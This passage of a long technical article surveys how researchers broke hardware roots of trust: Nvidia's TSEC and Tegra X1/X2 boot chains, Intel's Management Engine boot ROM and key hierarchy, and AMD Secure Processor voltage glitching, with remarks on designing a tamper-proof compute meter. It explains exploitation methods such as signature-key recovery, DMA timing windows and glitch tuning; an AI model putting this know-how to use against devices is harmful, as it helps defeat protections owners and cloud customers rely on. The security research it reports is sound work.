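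This was a clever repair, and hexkyz and SciresM write that it caught everyone by surprise. Attackers still controlled the boot processor before the handover, but they now had only an encrypted file that they could not decrypt. Fusée Gelée had not exposed the secrets in the TSEC. The new root of trust was sound as long as the TSEC could distinguish a genuine start-up from a staged one and nobody else could get into heavy secure mode.

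### A false view of memory

The hackers first tried to run the new TSEC program from their own software. The program detected this and left the boot processor in an endless loop. To find out how it detected their software, they examined the chip's memory controller and saw that something had tried to reach an address it wasn't allowed to access. Only the TSEC was running at that point, so it must have made the attempt while reading the hardware settings it was meant to inspect.

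The X1 has a unit that translates the memory addresses used by its peripheral devices, so that the operating system can confine each device to its own area of memory. An attacker could place the TSEC behind this unit. naehrwert, one of the researchers who had presented the earlier attacks, adapted code to set up the unit, and the group filled an area of ordinary memory with copies of the settings that the TSEC would read during a genuine start-up. The TSEC read the copies and accepted the start-up as genuine. It then decrypted the boot loader into memory that the attackers controlled and left its keys there too.

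The TSEC program and Nvidia's signature on it remained intact throughout. The program carefully checked the values it read, but not whether they came from the real hardware. A program in heavy secure mode can tell the TSEC to bypass address translation, which would have prevented this, but version 6.2.0 did not use that option. Version 7.0.0, which Nintendo released a couple of months later, used it and added more elaborate checks that made such tricks useless.

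A compute meter would face almost the same problem, because the owner's software configures much of what lies between the counter and the security processor, and could substitute a copy of the counter. The designers would need a fixed connection between the two that other software could not redirect at any point.

### Breaking heavy secure mode

Version 7.0.0 closed that route, but two groups of hackers were already working on the TSEC itself. One included hexkyz, plutoo and shuffle2, and the other consisted of SciresM and motezazer. Both started from the older signed program that produced the console's unique key.

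This program had two mistakes. To check a small unsigned program that had started just before it, it copied the unsigned program onto its stack, taking the length from an unsigned table and not checking whether the copy would fit. Intel made much the same mistake in BUP. The second, more unusual mistake, which hexkyz had found in January 2018, was that it computed the correct check value for whatever program it received and then left the value in memory. An attacker could read the value there and attach it to an altered program, which would then pass the check. Combining the two mistakes let the hackers string together fragments of Nvidia's code in heavy secure mode.

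vbe0201 points out that it would not have helped for Nintendo and Nvidia to correct the old program in a later release, because the hardware cannot revoke a signature. An attacker could supply the old program and the TSEC would accept it. Intel's version 11 had the same gap. On the TSEC, the patented operation made matters worse, because the key that a program receives depends on its signature. Changing the program that derives the console's key would have changed the key, and the old version would still have produced the old one.

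From inside heavy secure mode, SciresM and motezazer could examine what the secure ROM left behind after checking a signature, and from this they worked out how the check was built. Let *E*(*K*, *x*) stand for the encryption of *x* with the key *K*, using AES, a standard cipher. The secure ROM computes a hash *h* of the program and accepts a signature *s* if

*s* = *E*(*k*, *h*), where *k* = *E*(*S*, *c*).

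Here *S* is one of the secrets that programs cannot read, and *c* is a constant that Nvidia's software always sets to zero. Only the method of computing *h* was still unknown, and SciresM found it after about an hour of trying combinations.

AES uses the same key to produce a value and to check it, so every TSEC contained what was needed to sign new programs as well as to verify them. A chip that checks the public-key signatures described earlier holds nothing that would help a forger. The TSEC design was safe only while *k* stayed secret, but the secure ROM did not require *c* to be zero, so the caller could choose it. The patented operation encrypted a program's signature with a secret and returned the result. For a suitable choice of *c*, this calculation is identical to the one that produces *k*, so the hardware would reveal *k* and the hackers could sign programs of their own.

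They also found that the secure ROM checked a program's signature before decrypting it, and that the signature did not cover the setting that told the ROM whether to decrypt. If that setting was wrong, the TSEC would run a validly signed program as meaningless instructions, and with some luck one of these led into the attackers' code. They discovered this less than 24 hours before version 7.0.0 came out, and used it to extract the new version's keys without needing a flaw in the new program.

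hexkyz and SciresM expected Nintendo to block these methods eventually, so they turned to the secure ROM, which no update could change. They did not have its code and could not read it. What they did have was a sign of carelessness, since the ROM used the Falcon's ordinary memory as its workspace and let the caller decide which part. A Falcon can copy data in the background while it does other work, and a program that needs stable data has to wait for such copies to finish. The secure ROM didn't wait. A copy started beforehand could arrive in the middle of the signature check and overwrite the ROM's own working data.

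The two could not see the code, so they had to work out how to use this flaw by trial and error. Some debugging features that should have been off in secure mode still revealed which addresses the ROM had visited, and they tried thousands of variations to learn what each part did. They estimate that they spent a combined 300 to 400 hours on this in February 2019. Eventually they could run any program in heavy secure mode under any signature, and they recovered Nvidia's official signing key for the TSEC.

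This defeated the repair, and they extracted the keys from version 6.2.0's program. When version 8.1.0 fixed every software flaw they knew of, they extracted its keys too. The same method worked on the Falcon that manages power for the chip's graphics processor, though that Falcon has a different signing key. They say the fault affects every Falcon with the cryptographic unit and that Nvidia cannot mitigate it in existing hardware.

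hexkyz and SciresM succeeded about ten months after Fusée Gelée leaked. Their final attack took about two person-months of full-time work, a small effort for a company or a state with something to gain. They published their full account only on 19 November 2021, nearly three years after they had succeeded. They still had no copy of the secure ROM's code and doubted that anyone could get one without a microscope, but they concluded that a determined attacker does not need it.

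### The Tegra X2

Temkin believed that the X1's successor, the Tegra X2, did not have the Fusée Gelée flaw. Nvidia introduced the X2 in January 2016 for embedded devices that need a lot of computing power. Tesla used it in its Autopilot hardware, Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai used it in their cars' screens and entertainment systems, and Magic Leap used it in an augmented-reality headset.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* examined whether the X1's weakness to glitching was an isolated flaw or one the X2 shared. The researchers used a developer board, where they could run their own code at a later stage of start-up and read the part of the boot ROM that Nvidia had not hidden. There they found a loader that Nvidia uses for testing, which accepts a program over a serial connection and runs it with full privileges. The loader checks only that the program has arrived undamaged. Nvidia had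 not added a signature check, because the fuses in a finished product make the boot ROM skip the loader.

The fuses are permanent, but the boot ROM checks them with ordinary instructions, and a glitch can change the result. After about eight hours of automated attempts, the loader had responded twice. The researchers then narrowed the search to the timing that had worked, after which a successful glitch took less than ten seconds, and usually less than two. They extracted the whole boot ROM, the contents of the fuses and the keys that decrypt Nvidia's second-stage boot loader. They argued that a small implant on the board could repeat the glitch at every start without a noticeable delay.

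Somebody had leaked the boot ROM source code of the X1 and its revised version, the X1+, on a public website, and the researchers write that it greatly improved their understanding of the X2. The X1+ code contained most of the known software defences against glitching, such as making an important check twice, but the X2, an older design, had none of them.

Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed the result for the X2 and earlier chips. It said all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For the vulnerable chips, it suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough resin or a metal shield. This would slow down anyone tampering with many finished products, but according to the paper, an attacker interested in one chip could move it to a board of their own design.

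In December 2025, Katze described an unpatchable flaw in the X2's own USB recovery mode in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany. The flaw affects every X2 and gives an attacker the highest level of privilege. Katze also demonstrated it on versions 2 and 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot hardware. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, adds that the attacker needs access to the device's USB connection, so nobody can use the flaw against a passing car.

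Katze started the work because Magic Leap was shutting down the activation servers for its older headsets in mid-2024, which would have made the headsets useless. Katze first broke into a headset through mistakes in a program that runs later in the boot process, whose source code Nvidia had made available. To go further, Katze glitched a developer board to read its boot ROM and then found the USB flaw in the code.

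As on the X1, somebody glitched one device to get the boot ROM, which turned out to contain a flaw that works on all of them. Temkin was right that the X2 lacked Fusée Gelée, but it kept a recovery mode that reads data before authenticating the sender, and such code is difficult to write without mistakes.

It took almost ten years for someone to publicly break the X2's recovery mode, compared with about three for the X1's, probably because fewer people were trying. Millions of people owned the X1-based Switch, and some wanted to run their own games on it, while the X2 was mostly inside cars and industrial equipment. The flaw had been in the silicon since the first chip, so someone with a stronger motive than saving old headsets might have found it much sooner.

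### Later Tegra chips and the Switch 2

Nobody appears to have published a comparable break of a later Tegra chip's boot ROM. The most tempting target is the Switch 2, which uses a custom Tegra chip and launched in June 2025. TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026) reports that Nintendo sold 17.37 million of them by the end of that year. In the week of the launch, jpeisach wrote that the people who knew the first Switch best were calling its successor unhackable.

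Hackers have made some progress since, but only with software that runs after the chip has started. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* described how David Buchanan got a program with no special privileges to draw a checkerboard pattern. In July 2026, *Switch 2* (Noorali, 2026) reported an exploit that worked offline but could not install modified firmware or run pirated games.

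A more serious one followed on 18 October 2026. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, published a way to run code inside the console's system services, including the one that manages its files. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) called it the console's first public jailbreak. The jailbreak took about two weeks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hajhamid connected Codex to a first-generation Switch and a Switch 2 so that it could operate both and restart the Switch 2 after a crash. Codex first attacked the browser and briefly diverted its execution, but the Switch 2's newer memory protections stopped it there. It then found a way in through SmileBASIC, a programming app written for the original Switch.

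Hajhamid chose software for the older console partly because its root of trust was already broken. Anyone can decrypt and read that console's games and system software, and the new file service probably still resembles the old one. Because Nintendo had carried over its software, the 2018 break made it easier to attack a different chip eight years later.

The jailbreak is lost when the console is switched off (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*), and it cannot run copied games (Parreno, 2026, *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*). It relied on mistakes in software that Nintendo could replace, and an update had apparently fixed them by 10 November (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*).

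## Intel's boot ROM and key hierarchy, 2019 onwards

In May 2019 Intel disclosed CVE-2019-0090, a flaw in the boot ROM of its Management Engine. Like Nvidia a year earlier, Intel could not change the ROM in chips it had already sold. The flaw also threatened Intel's method for restoring trust in a compromised engine, because that method relies on secrets that only the boot ROM should handle.

According to Intel's advisory (2019), a partner company found the flaw first, and Ermolov, Sklyarov and Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported it later. The advisory covered thirteen flaws and described this one in a single sentence. Intel published a full explanation only in April 2020, after Positive Technologies had drawn public attention to the flaw.

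### Memory left open at reset

The engine shares its chip with other hardware blocks, such as an audio processor, a power-management controller and the Integrated Sensor Hub. The engine checks and loads the firmware for these blocks, so some of them can copy data directly into and out of its memory. A hardware unit called an IOMMU controls which parts of that memory each block can access. It does much the same job as the address-translation unit that hackers used to attack Nvidia's TSEC.

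Intel (2020) explains that this unit was off by default when the engine came out of reset. The boot ROM had to switch it on, and for several hundred microseconds before that, nothing checked which hardware blocks were reading or writing the engine's memory, which the ROM was already using. Another block could therefore read or overwrite the ROM's data, and take control by stringing together fragments of the ROM's own code. Intel's signature on the firmware was no defence, because the attacker would control the code that checks signatures.

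Intel fixed this in later hardware by having the unit start switched on, so it blocks all such transfers until the engine's firmware allows them. The white paper lists Ice Lake, Comet Lake and Tiger Lake among the platforms with the fix.

### What the demonstration needed

An attacker has to control a block that can make these transfers and is running while the engine restarts or wakes from a low-power state. Intel names three ways to get this control: finding a flaw in the block's firmware, gaining direct access to the transfer mechanism, or using a computer whose manufacturer had not completed a step called "end of manufacturing".

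That step is the last one in the factory. It locks the access rules for the flash memory, disables the commands used in production, and makes the engine read the manufacturer's settings from fuses instead of a rewritable copy in flash. Positive Technologies tested a computer with a Cannon Point chipset that had not been through this step. The researchers could write the fingerprint of their own key to flash, and the engine then accepted their firmware for the Sensor Hub.

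Intel called these "limited conditions", and they do rule out many stolen laptops. But some manufacturers evidently shipped computers without finishing the step. Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues (2022) write in *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* that Intel later split the step into three stages so that fewer manufacturers would miss it.

### The key hierarchy

The boot ROM matters so much because all the engine's keys pass through it. In the chips with the flaw, the hierarchy has four levels:

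| Key | Origin | Unique or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Family key (Intel's "Fuse Encryption Hardware Key") | Generated inside the chip's cryptographic hardware | Shared by a whole generation of chips |
| Chipset key | Random number that Intel burns into fuses, encrypted with the family key | Unique to each chip |
| Derived keys | Computed by the boot ROM from the chipset key at each start | Unique to each chip, and some change with the firmware version |
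| Attestation key | Random number that Intel burns into fuses, encrypted with the family key | Unique to each chip, though a group of chips shares one public key |

The keys in the fuses are encrypted because someone with an electron microscope can see which fuses have blown. This inspection destroys the chip, but an attestation key copied from it would still work on another machine. Because of the encryption, a thief needs the family key as well as the contents of one chip's fuses.

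When the engine starts, its cryptographic hardware generates the family key. The ROM copies the encrypted keys out of the fuses, locks the fuses until the next reset, and decrypts the chipset key. It then computes the derived keys. In outline, if *C* is the chipset key, *v* the firmware's security version number and *F* a one-way function, each derived key is

*F*(*C*, *label*, *v*),

where the label is a fixed piece of text that differs for each key. Some of the derived keys leave out *v*. Finally, the ROM erases the chipset key and the family key, and only then does it run any firmware.

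This order limits the damage from an ordinary firmware flaw, such as the 2017 overflow in BUP. Someone who takes over the firmware can find only derived keys, and Intel can change the important ones by raising *v*. A flaw in the ROM is worse because it can expose *C*, which stays the same for the life of the chip.

The first time the engine starts with new firmware, it checks Intel's signature and then stores a check value for each four-kilobyte page of code. At later starts it relies on those values, which is faster. One derived key protects them. TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* quotes Positive Technologies as saying that an attacker with this key could forge any part of the firmware. On that one computer, the effect would be the same as stealing Intel's private signing key.

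### Trust recovery, step by step

Up to version 14 of the engine, trust recovery worked as follows:

1. Intel fixes the flaw and raises the firmware's security version number. The computer's manufacturer distributes the new firmware, and the owner installs it.
2. At the next start, the boot ROM uses the higher number to derive a new storage key and a new "provisioning key". The engine moves its saved data from the old storage key to the new one.
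3. Intel's key-generation facility makes new attestation keys and sends them to an Intel server.
4. A program on the computer connects the engine to that server, which gives a new attestation key only to firmware that holds the new provisioning key.
5. Intel revokes the old attestation keys, so verifiers stop accepting them.

The fourth step is the important one because old firmware cannot obtain the new provisioning key, and so cannot collect a new attestation key. But the chipset key is a root value of the kind described earlier, so anyone who knows it can calculate every version's provisioning key. They could then collect the new attestation key at each recovery, just as honest users do. Intel acknowledges in its white paper that if the ROM is compromised, trust recovery "cannot be done securely anymore".

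Intel's attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), protects users' privacy by proving only that a signature came from some member of a group. According to Gehler and colleagues, Intel can revoke a private key whose value has become known, the unknown key behind a particular signature, or the whole group. If someone copied a key and kept it secret, Intel would have no reason to revoke anything. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* states that nobody can detect the theft. Revoking the whole group would also cut off its honest members.

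From version 15 the ROM issues the attestation keys itself, but they still come from the chipset key, so the same limit applies.

### Telemetry, clocks and counters

The white paper also lists how an attacker could affect each of the engine's functions, and two of the entries involve functions similar to those of a compute meter. On some servers the engine runs Node Manager, which reports on the machine's operation and limits its power use. Intel says that after a successful attack, the server might not obey the administrator's power policies, and "telemetry data are not trusted".

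The other entry concerns Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel's main processors that runs a program in memory the operating system cannot read. On client PCs, the engine gives SGX programs a secure clock and a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The counter lets a program detect that somebody has restored an old copy of its data. Intel says the flaw does not harm the rest of SGX, but its assurance does not cover these two services. A meter would need similar services to date its records and keep its count from going backwards.

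According to the white paper, providers of protected films would stop trusting the computer "with no recovery" and might send it only lower-quality video.

### Which chips can refuse old firmware

For computers already sold, Intel issued firmware that works around the flaw. On Cannon Point, the new firmware blocks the other blocks' transfers elsewhere in the chip before the engine resets or sleeps, and unblocks them once the IOMMU is on. Reinstalling older firmware removes this protection. Intel's table shows which of the affected chips have hardware anti-rollback to prevent this:

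| Chip or chipset | Hardware anti-rollback | What the computer's manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Lake | Yes | Enable it in the factory and support it in the BIOS |
| Gemini Lake | Yes | Enable it in the factory and support it in the BIOS |
| Skylake chipset | No | – |
| Kaby Lake chipset | No | – |
| Purley server and workstation chipset | No | – |
| Denverton (Atom C3000) | No | – |
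| Denverton, automated-driving version | Yes | Enable it in the factory and support it in the BIOS |
| Cannon Point | Yes | Support it in the BIOS |

All eight have the ROM flaw, although Intel knew of no way to exploit it in the automated-driving version of Denverton. Gehler and colleagues say hardware anti-rollback began with Cannon Point, but the table also lists it for the older Apollo Lake. They may have counted only the main line of chipsets and not the Atom-class chips, whose engine has its own version numbers.

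Cannon Point came with version 12 of the engine, which also removed some of what had made the 2017 overflow so useful. Intel researchers Hasarfaty and Moyal said in an August 2019 talk, *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, that Intel had moved the vulnerable destination information off the stack into read-only memory. BUP also lost the ability to create processes. Owners of computers with version 11 can still return to firmware from before Intel's 2017 patch. Intel's white paper says that the latest firmware stops the known attacks, but it explicitly excludes this rollback from the claim.

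### "Unfixable"

Positive Technologies announced in March 2020 that no firmware update could fix the flaw, and advised people to stop relying on the engine for disk encryption or to move to tenth-generation processors. It said Intel's patch blocked only attacks through the Sensor Hub. *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020) quotes the company's forecast that extracting the family key was "only a matter of time", and that afterwards "utter chaos will reign", with forged hardware identities and decrypted disks.

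Intel said it had blocked the known routes and corrected the hardware in newer chips. In a statement that Supermicro reproduced, it said that on an updated system the attack needs "physical access and specialized equipment". TechCentral.ie quotes Ermolov as saying that the attack was difficult but didn't need very expensive equipment, could be done at home, and left no trace.

Positive Technologies was right on the narrow question, since the faulty ROM is still in every affected chip. Intel's account fairly describes the risk to an ordinary user. In February 2020 Intel advised such users to install updates and "maintain physical possession of their platform". This is sensible advice against thieves, but it does not protect against an attacker who already owns the computer and wants to run the old firmware.

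The forecast of chaos has proved less accurate. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, published no earlier than 2024, reports that the researchers used the flaw to copy the boot ROM from a Cannon Lake platform but never found a working way to extract the fuse keys with it, because the short attack window made the attack too unreliable. They eventually extracted the keys another way, but only from older Atom-class chips.

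### Other routes into the Atom-class chips

Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Denverton are inexpensive chips that combine the processor and chipset. Manufacturers used them in small PCs, cars and other embedded equipment.

The first new route appeared within about two months of Intel's white paper. On Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, an attacker could reach the engine's memory during the same unprotected window through a debugging connection on the USB port, without taking over another block's firmware. Intel scored this flaw, CVE-2020-0566, at 7.3 out of 10. The port itself lacked a check, so it stayed usable for debugging on finished products. Intel's update switches the connection off once the manufacturer has completed the end-of-manufacturing step. Positive Technologies had said that Intel's first patch did not cover every route, and it was right about these chips.

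CVE-2021-0146 followed in November 2021. Intel's advisory (2021) describes hardware that lets someone with physical access activate test or debugging logic while the chip is running, and scores the flaw at 7.1. Intel designed the chips so that the fuse controller hands over the encrypted keys only when debugging is locked. Once someone has unlocked debugging, only a complete power cycle should return the chip to the locked state, and that would also undo any changes they had made. The researchers used voltage glitching to reset the part that tracks the lock state. The chip then reported that it was locked while their changes remained in place, and the fuse controller released the keys because it could check only the current state, not what had happened since power-on.

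Glitching normally requires wires and an external power source. Here the researchers used the chip's own voltage regulator, which they could control after unlocking debugging through older flaws, so they did not have to modify the circuit board. They still had to run the attack on each chip whose keys they wanted. Even so, designers of a compute meter could not assume that glitching always requires slow manual work.

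The original demonstration worked on Apollo Lake but not on Gemini Lake. Two Intel employees, Chandni Bhowmik and Ilya Wagner, developed one for Gemini Lake, and Positive Technologies later produced its own. Intel released firmware updates, but Positive Technologies maintains that a full fix would require redesigning the power supply inside the chip. Intel has since added a detector for voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitches, starting with its Alder Lake processors. According to Gehler and colleagues, attacks that modify the chip package are outside the detector's scope.

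### The shared key

The keys from the fuses were still encrypted, so the researchers also needed the family key. The engine keeps it in a hardware store that lets firmware use a key without reading it. The store has a stricter mode for sensitive keys, but Intel had not used it for the family key. In the less strict mode, the cryptographic hardware did not fully protect the key from the engine's firmware, and the researchers recovered it.

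Intel's stated reason for the choice was that the family key also has to decrypt the attestation key, which the engine must handle in ordinary memory because the store does not support that type of key. Positive Technologies replies that the hardware would have allowed this in the stricter mode too, and suspects that Intel's firmware developers misunderstood their own cryptographic hardware.

Positive Technologies published the family keys for Intel's Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips. A single chip from each family was enough to reveal the key shared by the whole family. An attacker must still read a chip's fuses to get that chip's own keys, but the encryption meant to make stolen fuse data useless no longer protects either family. The company says newer chips have the same weakness, though an attacker would first need to run code on their Management Engines.

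A press release carried by Zawya says Intel rejected this report and declined to act on it. The release also promotes Positive Technologies' products and warns that attackers could implant spyware, but it reports no known victims. SecurityWeek noted that the United States had sanctioned Positive Technologies in 2021 over alleged ties to Russian intelligence. The sanctions are a reason to be careful with the company's marketing, but Intel has repeatedly credited Positive Technologies' researchers with finding real flaws.

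### SGX keys, 2024 to 2026

Ermolov then turned to the root keys of SGX, which the main processor uses to prove to outsiders that a program is running in protected memory. On 26 August 2024 he announced that he had extracted one of them, the Root Provisioning Key, and that a second was also compromised.

Three days later, Intel (2024) replied that the findings were "not surprising". The researchers had physical access to machines that lacked current updates and whose manufacturer had not write-protected the flash as recommended, and they had used flaws known since 2017. Intel said those flaws affected only Denverton, Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, and that of these only the two Gemini Lake families support SGX. It added that the extracted key was encrypted and that decrypting it would expose only one machine. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* agreed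 that the keys were unusable and said no remedy was necessary.

The encryption lasted another nineteen months, until Ermolov reported on 31 March 2026 that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) confirmed that this key decrypts the SGX key of an individual device. It again pointed to the old flaws, the missing updates and the incomplete manufacturing settings, and said its newer Trust Domain Extensions, which protect whole virtual machines, were not affected. Intel added the problem, as CVE-2026-20709, to an advisory first issued for an earlier debugging flaw (Intel, 2022). The entry's description of a "default cryptographic key in the hardware" and the key's name both suggest that many chips share it.

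Intel rated the new flaw as medium severity and said it would provide no additional mitigations. It again advised manufacturers to enable hardware anti-rollback, which Gemini Lake supports but which they had to switch on in the factory. Intel also announced on its forum an informational change to its SGX attestation service. For the first affected Gemini Lake model, the service now refers verifiers to the advisory, and they have to decide for themselves whether to trust what those chips report.

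## AMD's Secure Processor: from firmware flaws to voltage glitching, 2018 onwards

In March 2018 CTS Labs, an Israeli security firm, published *AMDFlaws*, a much-disputed white paper claiming that attackers could run their own code on AMD's Secure Processor. The paper described the flaws only in outline and alleged that AMD's chipsets for desktop processors contained backdoors. But according to *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, AMD confirmed and corrected flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware. Two members of CTS Labs explained three of the flaws in a 2019 talk.

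CTS Labs had not discussed what the flaws meant for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's protection for virtual machines in the cloud. Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert examined this in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019). Their group at the Technical University of Berlin did much of the later work on the Secure Processor.

### A key that outlived the patch

The Berlin researchers found a mistake in how the Secure Processor's firmware checked signatures on the programs it loaded. The mistake let them install an altered version of the program that runs SEV, which they used to copy the keys that attestation depends on from three Epyc server processors. As proof, they published the paper's title signed with the stolen keys, so anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates. They withheld the details of the mistake because no software update could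 fully undo the damage.

AMD had already corrected the mistake, but the Secure Processor, like version 11 of Intel's engine, had no anti-rollback protection. Its boot ROM still accepted the flawed firmware because AMD had signed it. An administrator could reinstall the old version, in some cases over the network, because some motherboards did not check the updates they received. AMD told the researchers that it could change a fuse setting so that chips would accept only firmware signed with a different key. About a year after the first reports, the researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard manufacturers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

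Changing the signing key would not have restored trust in attestation. The chip computed its attestation key from the fuses alone, so the key stayed the same for the life of the processor, whatever firmware it ran. An attacker who stole it could still sign valid statements after every later update. Customers could demand a minimum version of SEV, but the SEV firmware enforced that rule itself, and altered firmware could report any version.

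Altered firmware could also decrypt a customer's memory. SEV's debugging commands for this should work only if the customer has allowed them, but the researchers removed that condition. They also saw a commercial motive for cheating, since encryption prevents cloud operators from saving memory by storing identical data from several customers only once. A dishonest operator could charge extra for SEV, leave it off, and use a stolen key to convince customers that it was on.

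The paper proposed making the attestation key depend on the firmware version. AMD did something similar in SEV-SNP, a later version of the feature, using the versioned keys described earlier.

In 2020 researchers found a flaw in the boot ROM itself. *faulTPM* describes it as a buffer overflow caused by data from the flash chip. The flaw affected AMD's Zen 1 and Zen+ processors, and AMD could not repair the ones it had already sold. The ROM did not have this flaw from Zen 2 onwards, so the Berlin group needed a different attack.

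### How a glitch defeats a correct check

AMD could correct each of these flaws, at least in its next chip. Voltage glitching is harder to guard against because it can make a correct program give the wrong result.

A processor carries out an instruction by sending electrical signals through chains of transistors, and the signals must settle before the next tick of the chip's clock. Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops. If the voltage drops far enough at the right moment, the tick comes before the signals have settled, and the processor stores a wrong value or fails to carry out an instruction. In Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, Werling says that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code".

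Suppose a boot ROM compares two hashes and stops if they differ. The result of the comparison is a few bits in a circuit, and another instruction has to act on them. Disturbing either step can make the ROM carry on as if the hashes had matched. A code review would not find this problem, because the code has no mistake in it.

Most glitches only make the processor freeze, restart or report an ordinary error. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly when the check happens, find a disturbance strong enough to cause a mistake but not a crash, and restart quickly after each failure. The attacker can work out much of this by trial and error, and a determined owner can leave a machine running attempts overnight. The same technique worked on Nvidia's Tegra X2 and, later, on the Xbox One.

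### AMD's public key, 2021

The most valuable check to disturb in AMD's processors is the first one, in which the boot ROM compares AMD's public key with a stored hash. An attacker who gets a different key accepted can sign all the firmware that follows, and every later check will pass.

Buhren and Krachenfels, together with Hans Niklas Jacob and Jean-Pierre Seifert, attacked this comparison on one server processor from each of the three generations that then supported SEV. They could tell from the traffic between the processor and the flash chip when the comparison took place and whether it had passed, so they did not need any code running on the processor beforehand. They lowered the voltage with the motherboard's own voltage regulator. The main equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer, according to Sharma's *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock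 of electricity*.

| Generation | Processor | Successful attempts after tuning | Success rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | Epyc 7281 | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% | 13.5 minutes |
| Zen 2 | Epyc 7272 | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% | – |
| Zen 3 | Epyc 72F3 | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% | 46.5 minutes |

Fewer than 0.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, but each took only about three seconds, so the equipment could make some 1,100 an hour. The rates for Zen 2 and Zen 3 are rough because they rest on six successes each. The researchers warn that successes did not come evenly over time, so an attacker could wait much longer than the average.

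Each new processor needed about half an hour of manual work, followed by an automated search that produced a first success within six hours. The team prepared its Zen 3 system in under four hours. After that, the attack needed no supervision. The microcontroller could fit inside a server's case and repeat the glitch at every boot, though booting would take longer.

Once their own code was running, the researchers copied the boot ROM and decrypted the Zen 3 firmware, which AMD had started to encrypt. They also decrypted the memory of a protected virtual machine on a Zen 2 system with the latest SEV firmware. Attestation would not have warned the customer, because it measures the customer's virtual machine, which had not changed.

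AMD's versioned keys did not help either. The newer the firmware, the fewer times the chip applies the one-way function *H* to the secret root value *K*. The boot ROM reads the version number from the firmware's header and relies on AMD's signature to guarantee that it is correct. Once the ROM had accepted the researchers' key, they could sign a header with the version set to 255, the highest possible. The ROM then applied *H* zero times and returned *K* unchanged. The researchers used the secrets they extracted to calculate the Zen 3 processor's attestation keys for every possible firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet written.

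They suggested computing the key from a hash of the firmware, so that a forged program would receive a key that matched only that program. AMD would then need a new key after every update, however minor, and could no longer let customers accept an older version.

Preventing the glitch is also difficult. Sensors can detect sudden changes in voltage, and Nvidia has patented a design in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other, but a detector may miss glitches of some shapes. Building the voltage regulator into the chip would not be enough, because an electromagnetic pulse can cause similar errors. Software can repeat important checks and represent "yes" and "no" by very different strings of bits, so that one changed bit cannot turn one into the other. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they slow the program. The slides from the group's 2021 Black Hat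 talk listed the available mitigations for processors already on sale as "none".

### One chip's key, another chip's attestation

An attestation key is a number, so it works as well on an attacker's laptop as in the chip it came from. The attack therefore threatened machines that nobody had glitched.

When a customer checks an SEV server, the operator supplies an identifier for the processor. The customer uses it to fetch a certificate from AMD, then checks the signatures back to AMD's root key. Valid signatures show that the attestation came from a genuine AMD processor's key, but not that the customer's virtual machine is running on that processor. An operator who has extracted one key can supply the matching identifier and run the virtual machine elsewhere, even on a computer without SEV.

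The same trick can expose a virtual machine that is already running safely, because cloud operators routinely move virtual machines between servers. In the original SEV, the first server's Secure Processor checks that the destination is genuine and then encrypts the memory so that only the destination can read it. An attacker with a stolen key can pose as the destination and decrypt the memory, even if the first server has no flaw. In SEV-SNP, a separate program called a migration agent handles the move, and the attacker uses a false attestation to get the virtual machine to accept a malicious agent.

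An attacker has to glitch each chip separately, but here the damage from one chip could spread to every server of the same processor generation. A compute meter could limit this if the verifier recorded which key belonged to which chip, because a stolen key could then sign only for the chip it came from. If the verifier accepted any key with a valid certificate, an attacker could use one stolen key to sign records that appeared to come from many chips.

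### "Not a remote attack"

AMD replied that the 2021 work did not describe a remote attack, as Carnevale reports in *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*. According to SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments*, the four hours of preparation also significantly lowered the risk in practice.

Buhren answered in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that an administrator "could buy the CPU somewhere and use the extracted keys" in the data centre. The CPU would only need to be the same generation as the target. Someone could then do the four hours of work on a workbench, without touching the target server.

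AMD had sold SEV as protection against whoever runs the machine. Its reply that someone has to attach wires to a processor was true, but it ignored the attacker SEV was supposed to stop. Data centre staff can open the servers, and a malicious administrator has time to carry out the attack. The reply would have been a reasonable defence of a product meant to stop hackers on the internet.

### From servers to laptops

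The Berlin group had also predicted in its 2021 talk that glitching would compromise AMD's firmware TPM. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores keys and records which software a computer has started, and Windows 11 requires one. A TPM can be a separate chip, but thieves can eavesdrop on the connection between that chip and the main processor. AMD's version avoids this because it runs as a program on the Secure Processor.

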